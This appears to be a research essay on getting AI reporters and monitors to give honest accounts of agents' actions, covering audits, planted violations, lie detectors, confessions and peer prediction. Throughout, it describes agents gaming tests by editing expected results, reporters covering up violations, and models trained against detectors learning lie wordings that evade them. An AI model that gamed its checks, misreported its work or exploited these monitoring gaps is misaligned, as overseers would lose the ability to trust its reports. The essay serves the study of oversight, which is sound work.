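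Limiting the reporter to yes-or-no answers and checking the answers against each other removes the simplest codes. The reporter can still give any answer on matters that the human can't check. The Alignment Research Center's extreme example is a question about the far side of the moon, where any answer is consistent with everything else the human knows. The human may also be unable to check whether somebody rigged the camera, so a reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The center regards this as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and it gave prizes to proposals that fail only in this way.

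Replacing the second AI with a person doesn't help. A human simulator's answers describe a world that works as the human expects, so a person who uses them to predict the rest of the video will do well.

### Training with stronger and stronger judges

If the human judge misses things, the developer can look for a better one. Suppose *H*(1) is a person who reads a record once, *H*(2) is a person who spends an afternoon on it, *H*(3) is a team with AI assistants, and so on up to *H*(*N*), the best judge available. The developer trains the reporter on labels from all of them, hoping it will learn how the labels improve with better judges and extrapolate to the truth.

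The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a judge who is somewhat better than *H*(*N*) but still misses some violations. The labels provide no evidence against this reporter. Marking each label with the number of the judge who made it, and then asking for the answer of a judge with a very high number, may not fix this. A model can fit the marked labels by learning how these particular judges produced them, which gives no guidance about how a judge who never existed would answer.

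AI assistants could raise *H*(*N*) considerably. Christiano and his co-authors doubt that assistants could always raise it enough with a reasonable amount of resources, since explaining something can take many more resources than learning to predict it. They compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, ran a small test of marking labels. A model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* was the judge's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described how suggestible the judge was. Afterwards, the researchers described a judge with no suggestibility, which had not appeared in training.

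Models without these descriptions accepted wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with an average of 22% for models with them. That average covers nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the description and three did not. The test was also easier than the problem it stands for, because the training data included judges that rewarded the truth most. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model only had to extrapolate from those cases. A developer whose best judge misses the template trick has no such examples for that trick.

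In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% without labels and 82% before any training on slanted articles.

### Learning without human judges

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that tries to do without human judgement. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where models do much better than people, the method reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes give answers that its overseers could not have supplied.

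The method finds whatever distinction stands out most to the model, which may not be the one the developer wants. In a test designed to be impossible, the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method failed, as they had expected.

Canavan and colleagues found failures that are closer to the reporter's situation. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation instead mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points. They suspect that agreement stands out more to a language model than punctuation does. An action record often contains the actor's statement that it has done what the user asked, and a method influenced by such statements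 could end up repeating the actor's account. Without correct labels for comparison, the developer would have no sign of this.

### Withholding the instructions

The developer also chooses what the reporter sees. This choice does little about human simulators, which read the record anyway, but it can make plain repetition harder. AI judges of agents' work commonly receive both the instruction and the record. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, includes a prompt with the instruction, then the record, then the question of whether the agent completed the instruction.

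Giving a judge the request without the record is a mistake. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and used a program to insert single faults into correct runs. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, because its input was the same as for the original correct run. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged correct runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 correct runs. Real records will be harder to judge, because these faults were artificial and inserted one at a time.

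The opposite arrangement is to give the reporter the record but not the instructions. In the coding example, the reporter first describes what the agent did, for instance, "Changed the expected total in the test file from 10.75 to 10.74. Ran the tests, which passed." Then somebody compares this description with the instruction not to edit the test file. Both texts are short, so the developer can do this in seconds.

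The overseer still has to reward the description for being accurate. If it pays for agreement with the instructions after all, withholding them changes surprisingly little. Let *q* again be the probability that the actor follows its instructions, and let *p* be the probability that the reporter can work out the instructions from the record. A reporter that repeats the instructions when it can work them out, and otherwise describes the record accurately, earns on average

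*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

With *q* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, this is 0.995, compared with 0.95 for a reporter that is always accurate. Withholding the instructions reduces the gain from covering up violations only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.045.

For coding, *p* could plausibly be as high as 0.9. The record probably starts with the agent running the failing test, and agents tend to restate the task in their messages and written reasoning. The overseer could delete those passages before handing over the record, but they are also evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor does better when it can read the agent's reasoning. Deletion also may not work. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals to hide parts of the input at random and objected that a human simulator can estimate the missing parts and give its best answer under that uncertainty.

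The reporter also lacks the information to identify what is relevant. If the record contains 60 file edits and the description has room for 20, a reporter choosing at random would include the edit to the test file in one description out of three. A capable model would do better than chance here, because changing the expected result of a test is suspicious. It would have much less evidence with an instruction such as "stay within what the customer asked for", where a violation can look like ordinary work. Longer descriptions leave out less, but the developer then has to do more of the reading that the reporter was supposed to save.

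An overseer can tell the reporter what to look for without revealing which answer it cares about, at least if the record doesn't reveal it. The overseer could use one checklist for every task, covering files changed, messages sent and permissions altered. Or it could give the reporter ten possible instructions, only one of which the actor received, and ask about each, though the reporter would then have to give ten answers instead of one.

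Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures the effect of taking the instructions away from a reporter, but there is some evidence on splitting the work into two steps. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes existing judges of web agents that work from another model's account of the screen, such as a caption of the final page. According to *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, current monitors often perform better with less information about what an agent thought and did. *Less Is More for Monitors*, a summary of that work, reports a gain of 16.8 points in one test when one model picked out relevant excerpts and another scored them. But the first model needs some idea of what is relevant, so the result supports splitting the work more than it supports hiding the instructions.

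The comparison step can also go wrong if a model performs it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a reporter's claim about one round of a simple game and the verified result of that round, then asked whether the reporter was honest. The models caught lying reporters almost every time. But one with 72 billion parameters also called honest reporters liars 38% of the time when the game was unchanged, and 58% of the time when the payouts had changed. If a comparison step wrongly flagged 38% of compliant episodes, a developer with 95 compliant episodes and 5 violations would get about 36 false alarms along with the 5 real ones. The game is artificial and the models answered with a single letter, so the figures may not carry over to a plain rule about one file. They are still a good reason to measure false alarms separately before using a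 model for the comparison.

### Tying claims to entries in the record

A second option is to let the reporter see the instructions but require it to cite an entry in the record for every claim. For example, the claim "The agent corrected the rounding" would need the number of the command that corrected it and a quotation from that command. A program can check that the entry exists and contains the quoted words. This check proved essential in the scheme built by Li and colleagues.

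Citations make pure repetition harder, since the instructions contain no entry numbers, but a reporter can still choose which entries to cite. Suppose the agent corrects the rounding at entry 212, gets a slightly different total, changes the expected total at entry 301 and passes all tests at entry 390. A report that cites only entries 212 and 390 would make no false claims, but the developer would still believe that the agent had followed the instruction.

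The most important claim, that the agent left the test file alone, is also the hardest to support with citations, because it concerns every entry. The overseer can make it citable by asking the reporter for every entry that touches the test file and an explanation of each. A program can list the entries for a named file, so the reporter can't leave one out. The list would miss the template trick unless the program also recorded which files each script changed.

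Where no program can make the list, the reporter can give a verdict on every entry. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. For each step, the AI judge has to state which parts of the task the step serves, whether those parts are feasible at that point, and whether the agent makes progress on them or completes them. A record can have hundreds of steps, and a task can have tens of parts. The researchers compare the verdicts with those of human annotators, both for each step and for the whole task, so they can detect a judge that misreads the record but still gets the overall result right.

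A reporter could still mark all 400 entries of a record "no violation" without reading them, and it would nearly always be right if nearly all of them are harmless. But each false verdict is now tied to a specific entry, which a person can check without reading the other 399. A truthful reporter that understands the template trick can also explain it by citing the script and the line that rebuilds the test file. The developer would probably have missed that line on their own, but can confirm the explanation once they know where to look.

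## Verifying reports with audits and planted violations

Somebody still has to look up the entries that a reporter cites for its claims. An *audit* is an expensive check that establishes what the actor did in one episode. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about research at FAR.AI, Cundy says that reading one coding agent's transcript closely enough to find deception could cost thousands of dollars. If audits cost anything close to that, the overseer needs to know how few are enough.

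### How often to audit

Suppose the coding agent has changed the expected total and the reporter's reading of the record shows it. A false "complied" earns 1 if nobody audits the episode and −*L* if somebody does. A truthful "did not comply" earns *h*, which lies between 0 and 1. If the overseer audits a random share *r* of the "complied" reports, the false report earns on average

(1 − *r*) − *rL* = 1 − *r*(1 + *L*).

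The truthful report earns more when

*r* > (1 − *h*)/(1 + *L*).

With *h* = 0 and *L* = 9, the overseer has to audit more than 10% of the "complied" reports. Raising *h*, the payment for a reported violation, to 0.5 lowers this threshold to 5%. If *h* were above 1, the reporter would earn more by accusing the agent every time, so the overseer would have to check reports of violations too.

A larger penalty also lowers the threshold, to 1% when *L* = 99 and *h* = 0. An employer can't fine a human inspector without limit, but a training reward is only a number, so the penalty can be set very high. However, each round of training uses only a sample of reports, and the audits may miss every false one. With *L* = 99 and 2% of reports audited, a false report loses 1 on average. But if a round contains 50 false reports, there is a 36% chance that none of them is audited, and that round then reinforces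 all 50. Over many rounds the penalty should still discourage false reports, though learning will be slow and erratic.

The formula assumes that an audit always finds the violation. If it finds one only with probability *d*, the threshold becomes (1 − *h*)/(*d*(1 + *L*)). A developer whose audits miss half of all violations therefore has to audit twice as often. For the template trick, *d* may be zero, in which case no audit rate is high enough. The developer can't set the audit rate from an average value of *d*, because a reporter can truthfully report the violations that auditors find and omit the rest.

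Auditing at just above the threshold has another cost. A reporter often has only a suspicion, say a probability *s* that the agent broke the instruction. If the overseer pays *h* for every "did not comply", that report earns more than "complied" when

*s* > (1 − *h*)/(*r*(1 + *L*)).

With *L* = 9 and *h* = 0.5, an audit rate of 5% gives the reporter no reason to report a violation unless it is certain. At 10%, it should report any violation it considers more than 50% likely, and at 20%, any it considers more than 25% likely. The audit rate therefore also determines how many of the reporter's suspicions reach the developer.

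### Checking only the reported violations

If only the episodes in which the reporter sends "did not comply" are audited, a reporter that always sends "complied" is never audited. Under this policy *r* is zero for every "complied" report, so covering up a violation earns 1 for certain, while admitting it earns *h*. The policy is still tempting because the "did not comply" episodes take little work to check and seem to be the ones that matter.

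The overseer could instead offer a bounty for reporting violations, for example a reward of 2 if a check confirms the violation and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, this makes truthful reporting the best choice without any audits of "complied" reports. But the bounty may have no effect in training, because a reporter that never sends "did not comply" never receives it and gets the same reward for every report. The overseer also can't estimate how many violations the reporter misses without auditing a few "complied" reports at random, so these audits are worth doing even with a bounty.

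### Too few violations to learn from

Random audits make honest reports earn more reward on average than dishonest ones, but they provide very little to learn from when violations are rare. Suppose that the agent breaks its instructions in 1% of episodes and the overseer audits 10% of all episodes. In 10,000 episodes, the overseer would run 1,000 audits and find about ten violations. The other 990 or so would confirm that the agent complied, and a reporter that always sends "complied" would also be right in those episodes.

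A *planted violation* is an episode in which the designers arrange for the instructions to be violated, so they know the correct report without an audit. Planting violations in 5% of episodes gives 50 known cases per 1,000 episodes, 50 times as many as the audits find.

Planting violations also gives the reporter more reason to read the record. With *L* = 9, *h* = 0.5 and an audit rate of 20%, a reporter that reads every record gets only 0.015 more reward per episode than one that always sends "complied", before any deduction for reading. If the overseer plants violations in 5% of episodes and penalises every one that the reporter misses, the difference rises to about 0.49.

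These gains depend on the reporter being unable to tell planted violations from natural ones. If it can't, planting violations in only one episode in 900 would let the overseer know of 10% of all violations, enough to meet the threshold for *L* = 9 and *h* = 0 without any audits. A reporter that can tell them apart can report the planted violations and cover up the others. This can happen even if the planted violations look natural. For example, if the designers always plant direct edits to the test file, the reporter has no reason to report the template trick.

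Planting violations also makes them about six times as common in training as in real use. A sign that is ten times as likely after a violation as after compliance would then indicate a 39% chance of a violation in training, but only about 9% in real use. A reporter that learned from the training episodes will therefore raise too many alarms. If it reports probabilities, the developer can correct them for the difference. If it only answers yes or no, the developer can give the planted episodes less weight in training, though this loses some of the extra signal.

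### Rahman's contract for a monitor

Some organizations already test inspectors with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. Both examples come from Rahman's 2010 working paper, *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*. The published version (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives a monitor a reason to work even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

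The working paper begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. A flat wage gives Bob no reason to count. If Ann paid a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he would report one without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch would fail in the same way. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

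In the formal version, a principal employs Friday to work and Robinson to monitor him. The principal privately tells Friday to work with probability *μ* and to shirk otherwise. Monitoring costs Robinson 1. If the principal told Friday to work, Robinson earns 1/*μ* for reporting that he worked. If the principal told Friday to shirk, Robinson earns 1/(1 − *μ*) for reporting that he shirked. Wrong reports earn nothing.

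At *μ* = 0.95 these payments are about 1.05 and 20. If Robinson monitors, he always sends the right report and averages 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, which leaves 1 after the cost of monitoring. If he rests and always sends the same report, he also averages 1, whichever report he picks. These payments therefore make him indifferent between monitoring and resting, and slightly larger ones make monitoring strictly better.

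As with the agreement reward, Robinson's payment depends on whether his report matches the instruction that Friday received, but Robinson does not see the instruction and the principal varies it. As long as Friday obeys, Robinson can match the instruction only by finding out what Friday did. If Friday always worked, Robinson could match it without monitoring, so he would stop monitoring, and Friday would then have no reason to work.

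For the coding agent, the developer could show the reporter the usual instruction not to edit the test file and secretly tell the agent to edit it. As with withheld instructions, the secret instruction must not appear in the action record, or the reporter can earn full reward by searching for it. Rahman's contract has the same weakness, since both men could avoid effort if Friday told Robinson his instruction. Developers can avoid this by editing a finished record instead, but then they have to make every later entry, such as the test results, consistent with the edit.

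The contract also assumes that the worker obeys, and an AI agent may not. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob is paid only if he reports no mismatch. He would still report the mismatch if he couldn't tell who had taken the money, because most mismatches would be Ann's and reporting those pays far more. A reporter that could tell natural violations from planted ones would earn more by covering up the natural ones. The overseer can prevent this by checking a reported violation before marking it wrong, which takes little effort when the reporter cites the line.

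Planting violations also makes the agent's work in those episodes useless. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. Similarly, a developer could have the agent give a temporary file an odd name and score the reporter on whether it mentions this. That would reward the reporter for reading the record, but not for recognising a violation.

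Rarer planted violations require larger payments. If the principal tells Friday to shirk one time in 1,000, the payment for reporting it is 1,000. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studied chains in which each monitor has its own monitor and neighbours can make corrupt deals to cancel a punishment. If rewards and punishments are bounded and no monitor has ethical motives, monitoring becomes impossible. This result doesn't apply to an overseer who does the audits personally. It comes closer to applying when the overseer hands the audits to a third AI and never checks that AI, although separately trained models may have no way to make such deals.

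### Code critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI used planted errors on a large scale to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques answers to programming questions (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the inserted bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on the ratings.

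Knowing the bug made the ratings more reliable. Without a known bug, contractors struggled to judge obscure claims and to notice what a critique had left out, and many answers contained no serious bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted bugs and natural bugs that people had found earlier. This is the most direct evidence that planting bugs helps a reporter learn.

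CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques in 63% of cases. The paper's abstract gives this figure as a comparison with human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives it as a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

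CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to contain false or trivial complaints. The team could adjust this balance after training. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *m* × number of passages criticised,

where a larger *m* favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer inventions.

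The right balance between catching violations and avoiding false accusations depends on how rare violations are. Imagine 1,000 episodes, ten of which contain violations. A cautious reporter that catches 60% of violations and wrongly accuses 1% of compliant episodes would flag six real violations and raise about ten false alarms. A more aggressive reporter that catches 80% and wrongly accuses 5% would flag eight real violations and raise about 50 false alarms. If the overseer scored reporters only on planted violations, the aggressive reporter would score higher than the cautious one, and a reporter that accused the agent every time would score higher still. The overseer therefore has to score compliant episodes as well.

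An episode without a planted violation may still contain a natural one. If 1% of these episodes do, labeling them all "complied" mislabels that 1% and rewards the reporter for missing the violations. Auditing a few episodes, particularly those where the reporter disagrees with the label, can catch these errors.

The CriticGPT experiments leave some doubt about how well planted bugs represent natural ones. The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious on average. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did steadily better, so a capable reporter might recognise that a bug was planted even when people can't. The code samples were also short and didn't include the multi-file work that today's agents do.

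### Training with an imperfect lie detector

An overseer could use an automatic detector to choose which episodes to audit, instead of choosing them at random. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested how this affects a model in training. They built 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant about facts the assistant has. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a senior executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and a deceptive one.

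The researchers trained a simple detector on 5% of the conversations to recognise deception from a language model's internal activity. Replies that the detector flagged went to a simulated expert who disliked lies, and the rest went to a simulated cheap rater who liked lies. A deceptive reply scored 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if it was caught, and a truthful reply scored 1. The researchers turned these scores into preferences between pairs of replies and trained a model with eight billion parameters on them.

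If the detector missed lies at random, the audit formula would apply. A lie would earn an average reward of 2 − 3*t*, where *t* is the detection rate, so telling the truth should earn more once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Models trained with GRPO, which samples several replies to each question and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, were much more deceptive than this predicts. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, these models deceived the user in more than 85% of their replies. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies was deceptive in 93% of its replies, and another whose detector caught 95% was deceptive in 8%.

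The reason is that the detector reacts to how a reply is worded, so a model that tries many replies can find wordings that get through. In one of the most extreme cases, every reply followed the same stilted template about initial reports and approximate figures. An average detection rate offers little protection once the model produces mainly the lies that the detector misses. Wording can't affect whether a random audit selects an episode, so an overseer who uses a detector to choose audits should also audit a random share of the reports that the detector passes, at least up to the threshold.

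Cundy and Gleave found two other ways to keep the model honest. One was to use DPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired replies, so the model never tries out replies of its own. This kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The other was to add a penalty to GRPO for moving away from the starting model. At a detection rate of around 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies deceptive and undetected. Both methods limit what the model can discover, but the reward still favours an undetected lie. The penalty also helps preserve the starting model's behaviour, which was already fairly honest.

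The researchers recommend a detection rate above 90%, along with a separate detector kept out of training to check whether the model has adapted. Raising the detection rate also produces more false alarms. The detector caught about 68% of lies when the researchers set it to flag one truthful reply in 1,000, and about 91% when they allowed one in 100. If 100 of 10,000 episodes contained violations, the second setting would flag about 91 of them, along with 99 compliant episodes.

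The experiment used one set of synthetic conversations, and it tested a model that lied itself rather than one that reported on another system. A model being trained to report could still learn in the same way which false reports its overseer fails to question. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether larger models would be safer. Detectors work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer missed lies to learn which lies go undetected.

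### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model reports on its own answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user, it received a further message requesting a confession. The confession had to list every instruction the answer should have followed, judge whether the answer complied, and mention any uncertainties. Another model scored the confession only for honesty. That score had no effect on the reward for the answer, and admitting a violation never lowered the model's reward.

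In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this, but still labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)". It admitted in its confession that these word counts were wrong.

Separating the rewards means an agent's explanation can no longer lower the rating of its own work. In the audit formula, a false confession no longer earns extra reward by protecting the answer, so the overseer has to offset a much weaker incentive to lie. Training still needs an honesty score, because a model that gains nothing from lying may also gain nothing from reporting accurately.

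Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. It would be about 9% if half of all answers broke one, and 44% if a tenth did. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

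OpenAI trained the model to confess without using labels showing whether it had complied. The company argues that this can work because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one that gets past the judge. To test this, the researchers used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in its answers, so the weak judge rated them as more accurate while a stronger judge found that their accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

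This is encouraging for reporters, and somewhat surprising, because models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment readily exploited a weak detector. One likely difference is that their rewards favoured a successful lie over the truth, while OpenAI's confession reward did not. But OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little computation and data. A false account may also be easy to produce when the judge can't follow the work. For example, a judge that doesn't understand the template trick would accept the short, consistent statement "The agent left the test file alone."

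### When the report also decides what happens

Developers usually base decisions on the reports they collect. For example, they may let an agent's change into the product automatically if the report is favourable and hold it back if it isn't. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that states its confidence in an action, is rewarded for the accuracy of that statement, and also gains if the overseer approves the action.

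They measure accuracy with the Brier score, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On its own, this score is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Stating a different probability lowers the average score by the square of the difference between the stated and true probabilities.

Suppose the company accepts a change if the reporter states at least a 90% chance that the agent complied, and each acceptance adds *v* to the reporter's reward. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% costs (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, so training favours the exaggeration whenever *v* is above 0.04. In general, the reporter gains by exaggerating when

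*v* > (required probability − true probability)².

With *v* = 0.01, the reporter gains by exaggerating by up to 10 percentage points. An overseer who knows this and wants to accept every change with a true chance of at least 80% can require a reported chance of 90%. The right changes then get through, but the developer can no longer tell an 80% chance from a 90% one, because the reporter states 90% for every chance in that range. If *v* is above 0.04, even requiring 100% would let through some changes with a true chance below 80%.

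The problem remains under a gradual rule. If the probability of acceptance rises by two percentage points for every point of stated confidence and *v* is 0.1, the reporter overstates its confidence by about 10 points. Detecting this from outcomes takes many cases, and an exaggeration half as large takes roughly four times as many.

The trilemma in the title is that, if some of the most useful actions fall below the required confidence, a system can't always choose the most useful action, state its confidence accurately and avoid being stopped. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest system will be stopped on those actions. The formulas for exaggeration are more useful to a designer. Lovén and colleagues also ran experiments with 540 configurations, in which models generated several outputs and a selection rule picked one, and report that the results confirmed their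 predictions. They repeated the experiments on two more families of models.

One proposed remedy is to have a separate critic write the report and to reward it only for accuracy. A reporter that did not do the work qualifies, provided that acceptance plays no part in its training. Acceptance could still affect training indirectly, for example if developers keep whichever version of the reporter lets the most tasks finish. The critic also needs as much information about the action as the actor has. If its estimates contain small errors, halving those errors cuts the loss in its score by about three quarters but only halves the number of actions near the limit that it wrongly lets through, so a critic with an excellent average score can still make many mistakes in the cases where its report decides the outcome.

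Confessions may run into the same conflict in deployment. OpenAI rewarded the confession separately from the answer. If a company discards answers whenever the model confesses, and later trains the model on how often users receive an answer, admitting a violation again lowers the model's reward.

If the developer learns the truth only about the changes that go through, the reporter gets no accuracy score for a change it blocked, so its report affects whether it is scored at all. Lovén and colleagues describe an earlier result on such cases, in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the report, and scales up the scores of rarely chosen options. A developer could do something similar without releasing suspect changes, by auditing a random 5% of the blocked changes and counting each result 20 times, so that on average blocked changes count as much as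 accepted ones. This corrects the accuracy score, but a reporter that also earns a reward for acceptance would still have a reason to exaggerate.

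## Scoring several reporters against each other

Audits and planted violations are no help against a trick, such as the template trick, that neither the auditors nor the designers know about. The overseer can still have several reporters read the same action record separately, and reward each one for how well its report helps predict the others' reports. This method, called *peer prediction*, dates from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The overseer doesn't need to know the correct answers, but the reports must be related because the reporters looked at the same thing.

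### The score and its guarantee

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. In each round, one model is the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and another is the *target*, which has answered the same question. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

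log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 1/8 without the source's answer and 1/2 with it, the source scores −1 − (−3) = 2 bits. If the source's answer misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 1/16, the source scores −1 bit. Each model takes a turn as source against every other model, and its total is the sum of its scores.

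Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that before anyone has formed an answer, all participants and experts agree on the probability of each combination of answers the participants might arrive at. With a shared prior and honest experts, the expected score equals the mutual information between a participant's answer and the target's, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. A participant can't make its answer reveal more about the target's by distorting it.

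But there are equilibria other than honesty. If every reporter always sent "complied", the expert would predict that word equally well with or without another report. Every reporter would earn 0, and none could earn more by changing only its own reports. Reporters that all swapped "complied" and "did not comply" would earn exactly as much as honest ones.

A second theorem covers participants and experts with different priors, as long as all the priors come from the same population. If both groups are large enough, honest answering is an approximate equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. The more the priors differ, the larger the groups must be. The training experiment described below had four participants and one expert, so this theorem gives it little direct support.

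### Experiments with weak experts

The experiments used models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, and 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. Training the deceptive model with DPO on 120,000 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training recovered less when an AI judge rated the answers from 1 to 10 instead, even if the judge had 7 billion parameters.

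That is a good result for such a small expert. But with DPO, the model could not search for answers that exploit the expert, and DPO had also kept deception low in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones without any training. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it became more resistant to deception as the gap widened. The researchers argue that an expert able to answer the question itself gains little from the source's answer. A weaker expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a deceptive one damages it more. The same pattern appeared with a model that was misleading because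 of RLHF rather than instructions.

The trend is uneven. When one test compared honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on 79% of questions with an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, 44% with one of 3 billion and 74% with one of 7 billion. In another test, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter AI judge reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject, from a correlation of 0.80 between average scores and accuracy in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one, which seems essential given these figures.

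The theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, and deception by groups is harder to deal with. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher in most of these cases.

### When all reporters read the same instructions

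Models that answer exam questions have little to agree on besides the answer, but reporters can also agree on what the instructions said. Suppose a company tells an agent to edit one of eight configuration files, each equally likely to be chosen, and two reporters then name the file the agent edited. The agent edits the right file in 95% of episodes. In the other 5%, it edits one of the other seven, each equally likely. Both reporters see the instructions and the action record, but the expert sees neither.

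If both reporters repeat the file name from the instructions, their reports always match. The expert gives the target's report a probability of 1/8 without the source's report and 1 with it, so they earn log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If both reporters instead describe the action record without mistakes, their reports also always match and earn the same 3 bits. The overseer can't tell from the scores which of these is happening.

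Real reporters make mistakes. Suppose each one misreads the record in 10% of episodes, independently of the other, and then names a random wrong file. Their average score falls to about 1.8 bits. If one switched to repeating the instructions while the other kept describing the record, the one that switched would score about 2 bits, because the instructions match what the agent did 95% of the time and the reporter's own reading matches it only 90% of the time. So honest description isn't an equilibrium in this setup. This is consistent with the theorem of Qiu and colleagues, which covers participants who each hold one private answer and choose whether to distort it. A reporter here has read two things and can choose which to report.

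Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identified this weakness in peer grading, where students mark each other's essays. Each student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at an easy signal such as its length. In their basic model, the easy signal is unrelated to quality and is the same for everyone. They prove that for every scoring rule that uses only the students' reports, without knowing how the signals are distributed, there is a situation in which all the students would be better off reporting the easy signal than reading carefully.

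The proof is short. The rule uses only the reports, which don't show which signal the students are reporting. Of any two signals that the rule can elicit, one earns at least as much reward as the other, and that one may be a worthless signal that takes no effort to obtain. The students can then skip the reading without losing any reward. Gao and colleagues add that whenever graders see a description of the object, they can turn the description into an arbitrary code and report that. For AI reporters, the instructions are such a description, and repeating them is even easier than encoding them.

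Reporters can score far higher by reporting something easy to see than by reporting something useful. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give an example in which half of all essays are good, half are long, and length is independent of quality. Every grader can see whether an essay is long, but a grader's judgement of quality is right only 70% of the time. Under the score used by Qiu and colleagues, two graders who both report length would get 1 bit each, while two who both report quality would get about 0.02 bits. Two who both report writing style, which graders judge correctly 90% of the time, would get about 0.32 bits.

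### Including the instructions in the baseline

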